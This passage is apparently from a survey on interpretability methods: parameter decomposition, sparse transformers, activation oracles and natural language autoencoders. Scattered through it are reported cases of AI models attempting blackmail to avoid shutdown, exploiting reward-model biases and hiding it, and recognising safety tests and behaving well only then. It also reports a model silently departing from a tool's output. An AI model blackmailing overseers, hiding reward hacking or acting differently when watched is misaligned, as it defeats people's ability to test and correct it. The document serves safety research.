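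The same check helped in a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and has material it could use to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Several features appeared to represent desperation, but most connected to later features about discussing desperation, and only one connected to features about acting on it. The model resorted to blackmail when the researchers strengthened that feature, but not when they strengthened any of the others.

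## Units in the weights: decomposed parameters and sparsely trained models

A transcoder may compute the same outputs as the layer it imitates, but in a different way. Some researchers avoid this risk by looking for units in the model's own weights. One approach splits a trained model's weights into simple pieces that add up to the original. Another trains a model so that most of its weights are zero and a person can follow the rest.

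### Splitting a weight matrix

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which treats all of a network's weights as one vector and splits that vector into "parameter components". The components should add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input.

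Take a matrix W whose rows are (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8). It turns the input (2, 0) into (2, 0), and the input (0, 1) into (0.6, 0.8). We can split it by columns:

- A has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0).
- B has the rows (0, 0.6) and (0, 0.8).

A and B split W by columns and add up to W. A alone handles the input (2, 0), B alone handles (0, 1), and only an input such as (2, 1) needs both. Splitting W by rows would give each output neuron its own component, and these would also add up to W, but (0, 1) would then need both components. The column split is therefore better by APD's standard. Since B writes to both neurons, the units this method finds need not be neurons.

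APD finds components by training. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, then runs the network with only the sum of the k highest-scoring components. Training reduces the resulting change in the network's output, the gap between the sum of all the components and the original weights, and a penalty that favours simple, low-rank matrices.

Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation whose researchers developed APD, reports that the method largely recovered the individual mechanisms of three toy networks. But APD needed a lot of tuning, and some components still mixed several mechanisms, probably because k is fixed. In the example above, k = 1 leaves out part of what (2, 1) needs, while k = 2 gives no reason to keep A and B apart. Nobody knows the right k for a language model. APD also uses a lot of memory, because each component is as large as the whole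 network.

### Testing pieces at random strengths

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed the need for k and most of the memory cost. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix separately into "subcomponents":

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent consists of only two vectors, u and v, so it takes up little memory. It measures how far the input points along v and adds that multiple of u to the output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows SPD to separate mechanisms in superposition.

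Small extra networks predict each subcomponent's causal importance on the current input. This is a number g between 0, meaning that the model can do without the subcomponent, and 1, meaning that it can't. Training then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask,

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 keeps its full strength, and one with g = 0 gets a random strength. SPD minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

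- the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents
- the change in the network's output when the masks apply to every matrix
- the same change when they apply to one matrix at a time, which is a less noisy signal
- the importance penalty, which adds up gᵖ over all subcomponents, for some positive power p.

On the input (2, 0), the right prediction is 1 for A and 0 for B, because the output stays at (2, 0) whatever B's strength. If SPD predicted 0 for A as well and r came out as 0.3, the output would be (0.6, 0), a squared error of 1.96. Predicting 1 for both would give the right output but raise the importance penalty from 1 to 2.

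The random strengths also reveal pieces that cancel each other out. If one piece adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, dropping both changes nothing, but dropping only one changes the output by 5. Because the strengths are random, SPD has to count both pieces as important.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested SPD on toy networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. One network stored five concepts in two dimensions. SPD found one subcomponent for each concept, with the right direction and within about 1 per cent of the right length, whereas APD's components had been about 10 per cent too short. They then added a matrix that passes two numbers on unchanged. SPD could have used 20 subcomponents for this matrix but used only two. A transcoder could keep dividing such a map into ever narrower features.

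A harder network used 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions. In the matrix leading into the neurons, SPD found 100 subcomponents, one for each function, each spread over several neurons. In the matrix leading out, it found 50 subcomponents that always acted together, where APD had found about 100 separate components. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think APD was wrong because of a badly chosen k. But they had not been sure beforehand which answer to expect, and SPD's result also depended on its settings, even in this toy network. When they set its importance penalty too high, SPD also split this matrix into about 100 pieces.

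### Decomposing a whole language model

On language models, SPD's random masks rarely hit the worst combination, and a deliberate search could find masks on supposedly unimportant subcomponents that made the output worse than random guessing. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore developed adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. While the subcomponents train, a second optimiser searches for the masks that do the most damage, and the subcomponents have to withstand those as well as random ones.

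To show why this matters, they describe a decomposition that would explain nothing. It has a separate component for every training example, each producing the right output for that example alone, and a leftover component to make the sum correct. The model would need only one component per input, and its outputs would be perfect as long as all the others were off, but the components would amount to a lookup table. This decomposition fails when the masks switch some of the other components partly on, because they interfere with the answer.

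VPD also penalises subcomponents that matter too often, because one subcomponent can combine two unrelated mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed some whose role depended on whether the input pointed along v or against it, much like the two poles of a gated neuron. Suppose for simplicity that every importance is 0 or 1. A subcomponent that matters on 8 tokens then has a penalty of 8 × log₂ 9 = 25.4. Splitting it into two that matter on 4 tokens each lowers the total penalty to 2 × 4 × log₂ 5 = 18.6, so training favours the split.

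They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small. This appears to be the largest language model decomposed this way in a research paper, although the blog post *SVD and VPD* (bigsnarfdude, 2026) reports a run on a model with 13 billion parameters. VPD split the model's 24 non-embedding weight matrices into about 10,000 subcomponents that the model actually used. On average, 205 mattered at each token.

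The table shows how well the model predicts text when parts of the decomposition replace its weights. The last column converts each loss into a share of the original model's training compute. For example, 12 per cent means that the reduced model predicts text only as well as the original did after 12 per cent of that compute.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
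| None (the original weights) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, with the unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with some predicted importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The second row shows that the pieces add up to something very close to the real weights, which is the method's main attraction. But a person who wants to interpret a prediction needs the small set in the last row, which loses a good deal of what the model learned. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that OpenAI reported 10 per cent for replacing just one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder. The comparison is rough because the models are so different.

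They also compared VPD with transcoders trained on the same small model. VPD balanced sparsity against accuracy better when each method used its usual training objective, but this advantage disappeared when they trained the transcoders on the model's final output, as VPD does. In an interpretability test, a language model had to pick the odd one out from a set of texts, and it did about as well with VPD's subcomponents as with ordinary transcoder features. The methods differed most clearly in how they used extra capacity. Larger transcoders kept finding more features, whereas VPD still used 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents, by a stricter count, when its capacity rose eightfold.

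VPD can also decompose attention, which neuron circuits and most transcoder graphs take as given. In the model's second layer, several heads attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one subcomponent of the query matrix and one of the key matrix, both spread over several heads. When they removed the interaction between the two from the attention scores, every head that had attended strongly to recent tokens stopped attending to them. An analysis that treats each head as a unit would have described this one mechanism several times.

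### Six parts or 150

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that would still produce "her" with everything else turned off, and found a set of six. Four carry information about the princess's gender to the next position, and two respond to the verb "lost" and promote a pronoun. With only these six active, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

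This explanation fails under adversarial masks, although it looks excellent without them. When the search could switch the discarded subcomponents partly back on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents are enough to promote "her", but they do not suppress other parts of the model that would promote different words. When the researchers required the set to withstand adversarial masks, it grew to 150 subcomponents, and the probability under attack was 0.443. They did not try to interpret all 150.

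Even a set of subcomponents chosen to withstand adversarial masks can mislead researchers if they test it with all other subcomponents switched off. On a second prompt, the model has to close an angle bracket and gives the right symbol a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues used adversarial masks to find a set of 158 subcomponents for this prediction. Removing certain attention subcomponents in the set from the full model lowers the probability to 0.015. Removing them with everything outside the set switched off leaves the probability close to 1, which wrongly suggests that they play no part. Removing them under adversarial masks lowers it to 0.021, much as in the full model.

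Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the same problem probably affects many published circuits, because other researchers also choose circuits without an adversary. The criticism also applies to VPD. The tests cover only the inputs and masks that someone tries, and a longer search finds worse masks. The divergence between the decomposed model's predictions and the original's was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40 after 320 steps. The researchers don't know how much robustness is enough, but they don't think complete robustness is the right goal, because every inactive mechanism adds a little noise and an adversary can keep exactly the noise that pushes in one direction.

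Editing the model is a more practical test of whether the subcomponents are real. Bushnaq and colleagues chose one that is active at the start of text emoticons and changed what it writes, so that the model tended to complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects elsewhere, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples gave better results, and they admit that they picked a favourable case. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, fine-tuned the same model through individual subcomponents and got better results after restricting training to one that dealt only with German.

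*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* is more cautious than the forum post announcing it, which describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Three of the method's settings need extensive tuning for each new model. Based on its published dimensions, the network that predicts the subcomponents' importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. A list of important subcomponents also does not explain how they combine inside the neurons' non-linear functions, a question Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study.

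### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained new models to be less tangled, rather than untangling a finished one. In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, each neuron reads from and writes to every entry of the residual stream. They forced most of these connections to be zero, which discourages a model from spreading one concept over many places.

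After every training step, their procedure keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. The model starts out dense, and the number of weights it may keep falls gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The procedure also limits nonzero activations to about one in four.

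They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit for a task, they attached an on-off switch to every node. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream. Switching a node off mean-ablates it, which means replacing its value with its average over the training data. They then used gradient descent to search for the smallest set of nodes that still does the task well. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so they substituted the gradient of a smooth curve.

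Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on the training data. The circuits were necessary for their tasks, since removing one while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance. Making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions, while making it larger with the same number of non-zero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions.

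The quotation-mark circuit has only 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive after any opening quotation mark. Another is positive after a double mark and negative after a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where its sign determines which mark the model predicts.

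That account includes every node and connection the model needs for this task. The neurons and channels involved have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so Gao and colleagues hope people could eventually trace such circuits without choosing a task first.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The same number of marks gives a lower average in a longer text. For example, two marks average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, even with none of its parts removed. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

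This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the explanation predicted behaviour on inputs that nobody had used to find the circuit. But Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, which they chose because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. The circuits for harder tasks still contain polysemantic nodes and fail a stricter test, which replaces supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other texts instead of with averages.

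*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests whether even single weights can be explained. It examines one of OpenAI's sparse code models and a matched pair, one sparse and one dense, trained on simple stories. In the sparse models, a substantial share of the non-zero weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense ones. Labelling each weight could help researchers who aren't studying a particular task, but they would still have to work out how thousands of labelled weights act together.

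### Training a network to follow a chosen algorithm

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* proposed interchange intervention training in 2021, which uses the causal-abstraction test as a training objective. The researcher specifies the algorithm in advance, whereas sparse training lets the model learn its own. The researcher also chooses where in the network a variable should be held, and training changes the network until the variable is there. Distributed alignment search instead keeps the network frozen and uses training to locate the variable.

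Suppose a network has to add three numbers, as in the earlier example, and a researcher picks a group of neurons to hold a + b. If a swap should give 12 but the network outputs 13, training adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to 12. Training also teaches the network to add correctly without a swap. Once the network gives the right answer for every pair of inputs, it passes the same test that researchers apply to finished networks.

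This gives people an explanation they chose, but it has the same limitation as the test, because a group of neurons that stores a and b separately would also pass. Someone still has to write down the algorithm first.

Gao and colleagues mention other ways to make a network more readable from the start. Some researchers have used activation functions that keep most neurons inactive, and others have trained small transformers whose circuits resemble short computer programs.

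### Can a sparse model stand in for a frontier model?

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Better software could reduce this gap but probably not close it, because graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's few non-zero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones, and that training a frontier model this way, or using the method to explain one completely, will be infeasible. They have not yet scaled the method beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

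A sparse model could still be useful if it showed how a particular dense model works. Gao and colleagues connected the two by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model before every attention and MLP layer. Training rewards accurate translation in both directions. It also uses hybrids, which run one model up to a bridge, translate its activations and run the remaining layers of the other model. The sparse model and the bridges are trained to make the hybrids' predictions match the dense model's.

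They tried this on a four-layer dense model. In the sparse model, they found a channel that records the type of quotation mark and changed it from "double" to "single". They translated the change through the bridge and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

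These results show that a readable channel in the sparse model can correspond to a direction that matters in the dense one, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. The dense model could work out the type of quotation mark differently and store the answer where the bridge has learned to find it. The hybrids only partly test whether the circuits match, because a four-layer model's eight attention and MLP layers allow 2⁸ = 256 mixtures of sparse and dense parts, and training covers only those that switch from one model to the other once. The bracket mistake is better evidence of a shared algorithm, since the researchers predicted it from a sparse circuit and then found it in dense models that had no bridge.

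Gao and colleagues suggest two less ambitious uses. Researchers could build a series of sparse models, up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and look for patterns that recur in dense models. They could also train a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important set of texts, such as cases of deception or refusal. The narrower model would take less compute to train, but researchers could use it to draw conclusions about the frontier model only on texts like those in its training set, and a deceptive model might behave deceptively on other texts.

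## Descriptions of activations in plain language

Neurons, features and subcomponents need labels before a person can use them, and someone then has to work out how the labelled pieces combine. Some researchers propose skipping both steps by training one language model to describe another's activations in ordinary sentences.

On this view, text is the best abstraction for a large model because it isn't limited to a fixed list of units. A sentence can express a relation or a suspicion that no dictionary of features includes, and other models can search and summarise thousands of such sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models which translate between activations and language could become the main way researchers examine networks. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang,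 Choi and colleagues, 2025) argues that explaining such complex activations by hand does not scale, but that a model can learn to do it because researchers can check its predictions against the network's behaviour.

### Answering questions about an activation

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced the LatentQA task in 2024. A reader model receives some activations and has to answer a plain-language question about them. Training requires questions with known answers, which are hard to find because nobody knows in general what an activation encodes.

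They solved this by choosing the answers in advance. As Barez and colleagues explain, a commercial language model writes a "control prompt" that gives the target model some trait or task, together with a question and answer about it. In one example from the dataset, the control prompt asks the assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics, and the user later asks whether it has any thought-provoking idea to discuss. The reader gets activations from this conversation and must describe how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions quantum paradoxes.

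In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained readers on much more varied data. They added yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, and a task in which the reader predicts up to 20 tokens before or after those whose activations it receives. The training set had about a million examples.

To give the oracle an activation v, they put a placeholder token in its prompt and change the residual stream at that token after the second layer:

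h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder, and ‖h‖ is its length. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the formula shrinks v to length 10 before adding it. This puts activations from different layers on a similar scale. The question follows as normal text.

One test used 20 versions of a Google model, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The prompts didn't contain the word, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In a second test, on a Llama model that secretly follows encoded instructions, the gap was smaller, with the oracle at 59 per cent and the best earlier method of this kind at 52 per cent. Methods that simply prompt the model were harder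 to beat, and did better than the oracles on one of the three kinds of secret.

An oracle can also guess its answer from the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles on LatentQA data, rewording a question shifted scores by about 10 per cent. One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, confidently invented a reason involving memorable brand names. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also lists vagueness among the faults of current oracles, and proposes better conversational data and activations from several layers as partial remedies.

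### A short list of concepts in between

An oracle's answer doesn't show which part of the activation it came from. Huang and colleagues at Transluce addressed this by passing the information through a list that people can inspect. Their encoder compares each token's activation with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps only the 16 that score highest. A decoder, which is a lightly modified copy of the target model, receives those 16 concepts and the question but never the original activation. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the concepts it keeps have to be useful for many questions.

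The encoder and decoder were first trained on web text cut into three pieces of 16 tokens. The target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, read the first two pieces, the encoder compressed its activations on the second, and the decoder predicted the third. The encoder was then frozen, and the decoder was trained to answer questions about what the model assumed about its users. With enough training, the decoder did about as well as a LatentQA reader that had access to the whole residual stream, although the encoder's compression hurt performance on some harder tasks.

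The list of active concepts lets readers check the decoder's answers. When Llama refuses a harmful request, it usually cites the user's safety, but the decoder's explanation was legal liability. Huang and colleagues found that some of the active concepts were labelled with liability. This shows that the decoder's answer had a basis in the activations, but not that concern about liability caused the refusal. The supporting concepts can also have odd labels, such as the names "Jeff" and "Luis" for a user whom the model assumed to be male.

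### Natural language autoencoders

All these readers learn from questions that someone thought to ask. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, needs no questions. It consists of two language models, a verbaliser that turns an activation into text and a reconstructor that turns the text back into an activation. Anthropic explains the second model as a substitute for checking descriptions directly, since nobody knows what an activation really encodes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair as follows:

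1. They choose one layer of the target model and record its activations, mostly on ordinary text. For their main tests they used a layer two thirds of the way through.
2. They start both models as copies of the target. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Without this warm start, the verbaliser writes nonsense.
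3. The verbaliser then receives new activations, each in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes several descriptions of each.
4. The reconstructor reads each description and produces a vector ĥ. The description's reward is −‖h − ĥ‖², so a smaller error earns a higher reward.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the better-scoring descriptions more likely, while a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to its starting style. At the same time, the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions to reduce its error.

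The reconstructor is scored by the fraction of variance it explains. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. The fraction was usually 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training, which left 20 to 40 per cent of the variance unexplained. The main NLAs were for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and Anthropic also released some for open models.

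### What the descriptions turned up

Anthropic used NLAs in its safety checks before releasing Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions referred to the user as a native Russian speaker before the prompt mentioned vodka and well before any Russian appeared. Someone using an oracle would not have known to ask about the user's native language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and later found such examples.

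The researchers also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests without saying so. For each transcript, they described the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's response and counted the transcript as "aware" if any description referred to a test. More than 5 per cent of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its output. Among 50 ordinary coding transcripts, two counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate rose when the researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested and fell when they weakened it. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. These results support using the rate for comparisons, but a rate of 20 per cent does not mean that the model is 20 per cent confident that it is in a test.

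In a third study, an AI agent had to find out why a version of Haiku 3.5 behaved strangely. Researchers had trained the model to exploit supposed biases in the reward models that score AI answers, such as favoring recipes with chocolate, and to hide this. Agents with an NLA could identify that the model was exploiting these biases without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same generic text revealed individual quirks, such as adding chocolate, but not what connected them. But when agents could search only the pretraining data, a simple search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

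### How much could be put into words

Some of what a model computes may never be expressible in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoored model that may be unable to name its own trigger. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the J-lens, estimates how much is expressible. The lens gives each token a direction that makes the model more likely to produce it. The "J-space" consists of the vectors built by adding up a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

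This part accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations, but some kinds of reasoning depend on it. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 without writing "spider". Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer to 6. Similar swaps worked in 70 per cent of 50 two-step questions.

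To test whether the J-space matters more than other representations of the same idea, the researchers used another method to find a direction for each unspoken step, then split each direction into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside held about 10 to 15 per cent of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of cases. Swapping the part outside changed the answer in 28 per cent of cases, which fell to 6 per cent when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space later.

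The model relies on the J-space for some tasks but hardly uses it for others. Researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Suppressing the strongest J-space directions across many layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but barely affected multiple-choice knowledge tests or sentiment judgements.

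So a description of what the model could say would omit most of its activity but include much of its deliberate reasoning, which may be enough for some safety work. When the researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" in a blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. But the researchers warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour might run outside the J-space, as fluent Spanish does. The 10 per cent figure is only an estimate, because the lens misses concepts that have no single-token name and treats the rest as an unordered list.

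The figure is compatible with the 60 to 80 per cent of variance that NLAs recover from text, because the two measure different things. The J-space covers what the model is disposed to put into words. A reconstructor can infer much more from a description. For example, given a description of a passage as a historical chronicle that breaks off in the middle of a name, it can fill in the grammar and style that usually go with such a passage, whether or not the model would put them into words.

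### Guessing from the text

A system that describes activations may recover the prompt from an activation and then answer questions from the prompt alone. Its answers can then be correct without revealing anything new about the model being studied. Most of Anthropic's numerical tests of NLAs do not rule this out, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all of them.

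*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used planted facts as a stricter test. Three copies of a model, each trained to hint at a different secret word, were given identical text. An NLA trained on the original model produced a different answer for each copy. Since the text was the same, the verbaliser must have used something in the activations.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age and the period in which a book was written. They gave it either the text or NLA descriptions of its own activations on that text. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of asking, so the activations held information that it could not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone,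 so an auditor with a stronger model might learn as much by having it read the text.

The result doesn't show that Qwen had already worked out the writer's native language either. The verbaliser is itself a language model and could have inferred the language from clues in the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) reports that descriptions can reflect the verbaliser's own knowledge rather than the target model's.

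The evidence is less favourable for predicting behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen, Ong and others in which NLAs and several other tools were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether editing the prompt would change the model's response. This may be because activations contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

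### Invented details

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. One judge model, given only the descriptions, answered questions about features of the source text, such as its topic or tense, or picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates. Another compared each claim in a description with the source text.

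| Model | Questions about the text answered correctly | Continuation picked correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 98% | 93% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85% | 97% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 86% | 98% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83% | 99% | 76% |

Most claims failed the check, but the descriptions were still clearly informative. In one example, the text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicates that someone's real name is coming up, but the names it lists are "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude, where claims about a passage's theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations. A claim that recurs at several neighbouring tokens is also more likely to be true, so they advise looking for repeated themes. However,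 they could check only claims about the text. Auditors most want claims about what the model believes or intends, and nobody can check those in the same way.

Training for reconstruction doesn't remove the inventions. In Anthropic's runs, their rate stayed roughly flat, and when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, it rose as reconstruction improved. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction test itself is flawed, because a false sentence can pass it by containing enough information to identify the right activation. "Scott Gellell" is wrong, but it may help the reconstructor find the vector for an unusual surname beginning with G. Lek and colleagues also point to evidence that NLAs with different warm starts can reconstruct activations about equally well but produce descriptions that differ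 in plausibility.

A true description can also go unrewarded. Suppose an activation always has length one and is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but right and left average to zero, so the reconstructor has no better guess than before and its expected squared error stays at 2. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up. If the noisy copy points up and to the right, "horizontal" tells the reconstructor to choose right, and the description earns a reward. On three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth in invented claims.

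Bazzani and Mossing tried rewarding the verbaliser directly for true claims, using another model as the judge. Doing this briefly at the end of training made descriptions noticeably more accurate. When they applied the reward throughout training, the verbaliser learned to avoid errors by being vague.

### Hidden codes and substituted activations

The verbaliser and reconstructor could also develop a private code, in which odd phrasing carries information that a human reader would miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the descriptions.

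Copying the prompt is a simpler shortcut. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text, and it explained 0.64 of the variance. An NLA that read activations from 12 positions reached about 0.8, and its descriptions quoted an average of 11 consecutive tokens from the text. Quotation may therefore account for much of a high reconstruction score. Longer training can also make descriptions less useful. As reconstruction improved, the descriptions mentioned plausible methods for solving maths problems less often.

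None of these tests shows whether the model uses the information in a description. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) defines faithfulness as each claim being true of the activation and grounded in it, and explicitly leaves out the model's later computation. Researchers have to put the reconstructed activation back into the model to test that.

For the poem about the carrot and the rabbit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description at the line break to mention a mouse, a house and cheese instead of a rabbit, a habit and carrots. They reconstructed activations from both versions, took the difference and added it to the model's own activation. Opus 4.6 then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. But when they replaced the activation with the reconstruction from the edited description, the rhyme did not change. The same replacement worked on Haiku 3.5, at the layer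 where earlier research had located the plan.

The edit might just have made the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asks Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt indicates that even numbers earn a reward, and the model usually gives an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common, although the edit didn't mention any number. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. But the original behaviour is fragile, and the researchers had trouble reproducing it through Anthropic's public interface.

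### Wider coverage, less mechanism

An NLA can describe any activation at its layer, on any topic, without a hypothesis or a dictionary of features. It may also pick up information that the model stores non-linearly, which sparse autoencoders and linear probes can miss. In practice, researchers describe only a sample of tokens, because each description takes about 500 tokens to write. In the blackmail test, describing 50 random tokens missed some cases in which Opus 4.6 openly wrote that it suspected a test. The descriptions also depend on the choice of layer. For the model trained to exploit reward-model biases, descriptions from an NLA at a later layer mentioned particular biases but never the idea behind them.

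The descriptions don't show how the model gets from one state to the next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that an NLA can't show which part of an activation led to a sentence, how representations combine across layers or which algorithm the model follows. In one case, Opus 4.6 used a calculator that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out the answer and was relying on its own result. The researchers needed an attribution graph to confirm this. The graph showed that the model attended to both numbers when it wrote its answer, and that a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

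## Choosing the abstraction to fit the task

The researchers needed two abstractions for the rigged calculator. Some people think the whole field should work this way. They doubt that any single abstraction suits every purpose, so they would pick whichever one helps with the task and judge it by the result.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team argue for this view. The team had aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but dropped that goal during 2025.

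### One vector and a broken safety test

In their leading example, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found no misaligned behaviour. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action whenever it recognised one, so the tests were measuring its awareness of being tested.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic got round this by steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations or subtracting one. As Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk, explains, they compared the activations on a prompt like "you're in a test" with those on a prompt like "you are talking to a real user". They then subtracted the difference while the model ran:

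h′ = h − α(h_test − h_user)

Here α sets the strength of the change. With the vector subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8 per cent of cases.

Lindsey's team didn't need a circuit for this and had only a rough idea of how the model recognised tests. Nanda and colleagues expected sparse autoencoders to help find such an abstract direction, but they did no better than a single pair of prompts.

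The 8 per cent figure is reliable only if the vector has no effect beyond the intended one. If it also carried some concept related to misbehaviour, subtracting it could itself cause the behaviour that the test was meant to reveal. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened but say that researchers must check for it. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it any more likely to attempt blackmail, so a model that does not mention a test may still be reacting to it. Researchers also cannot choose the vector that produces the most misbehaviour, because the rate would then no longer measure anything.

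### The argument for pragmatism

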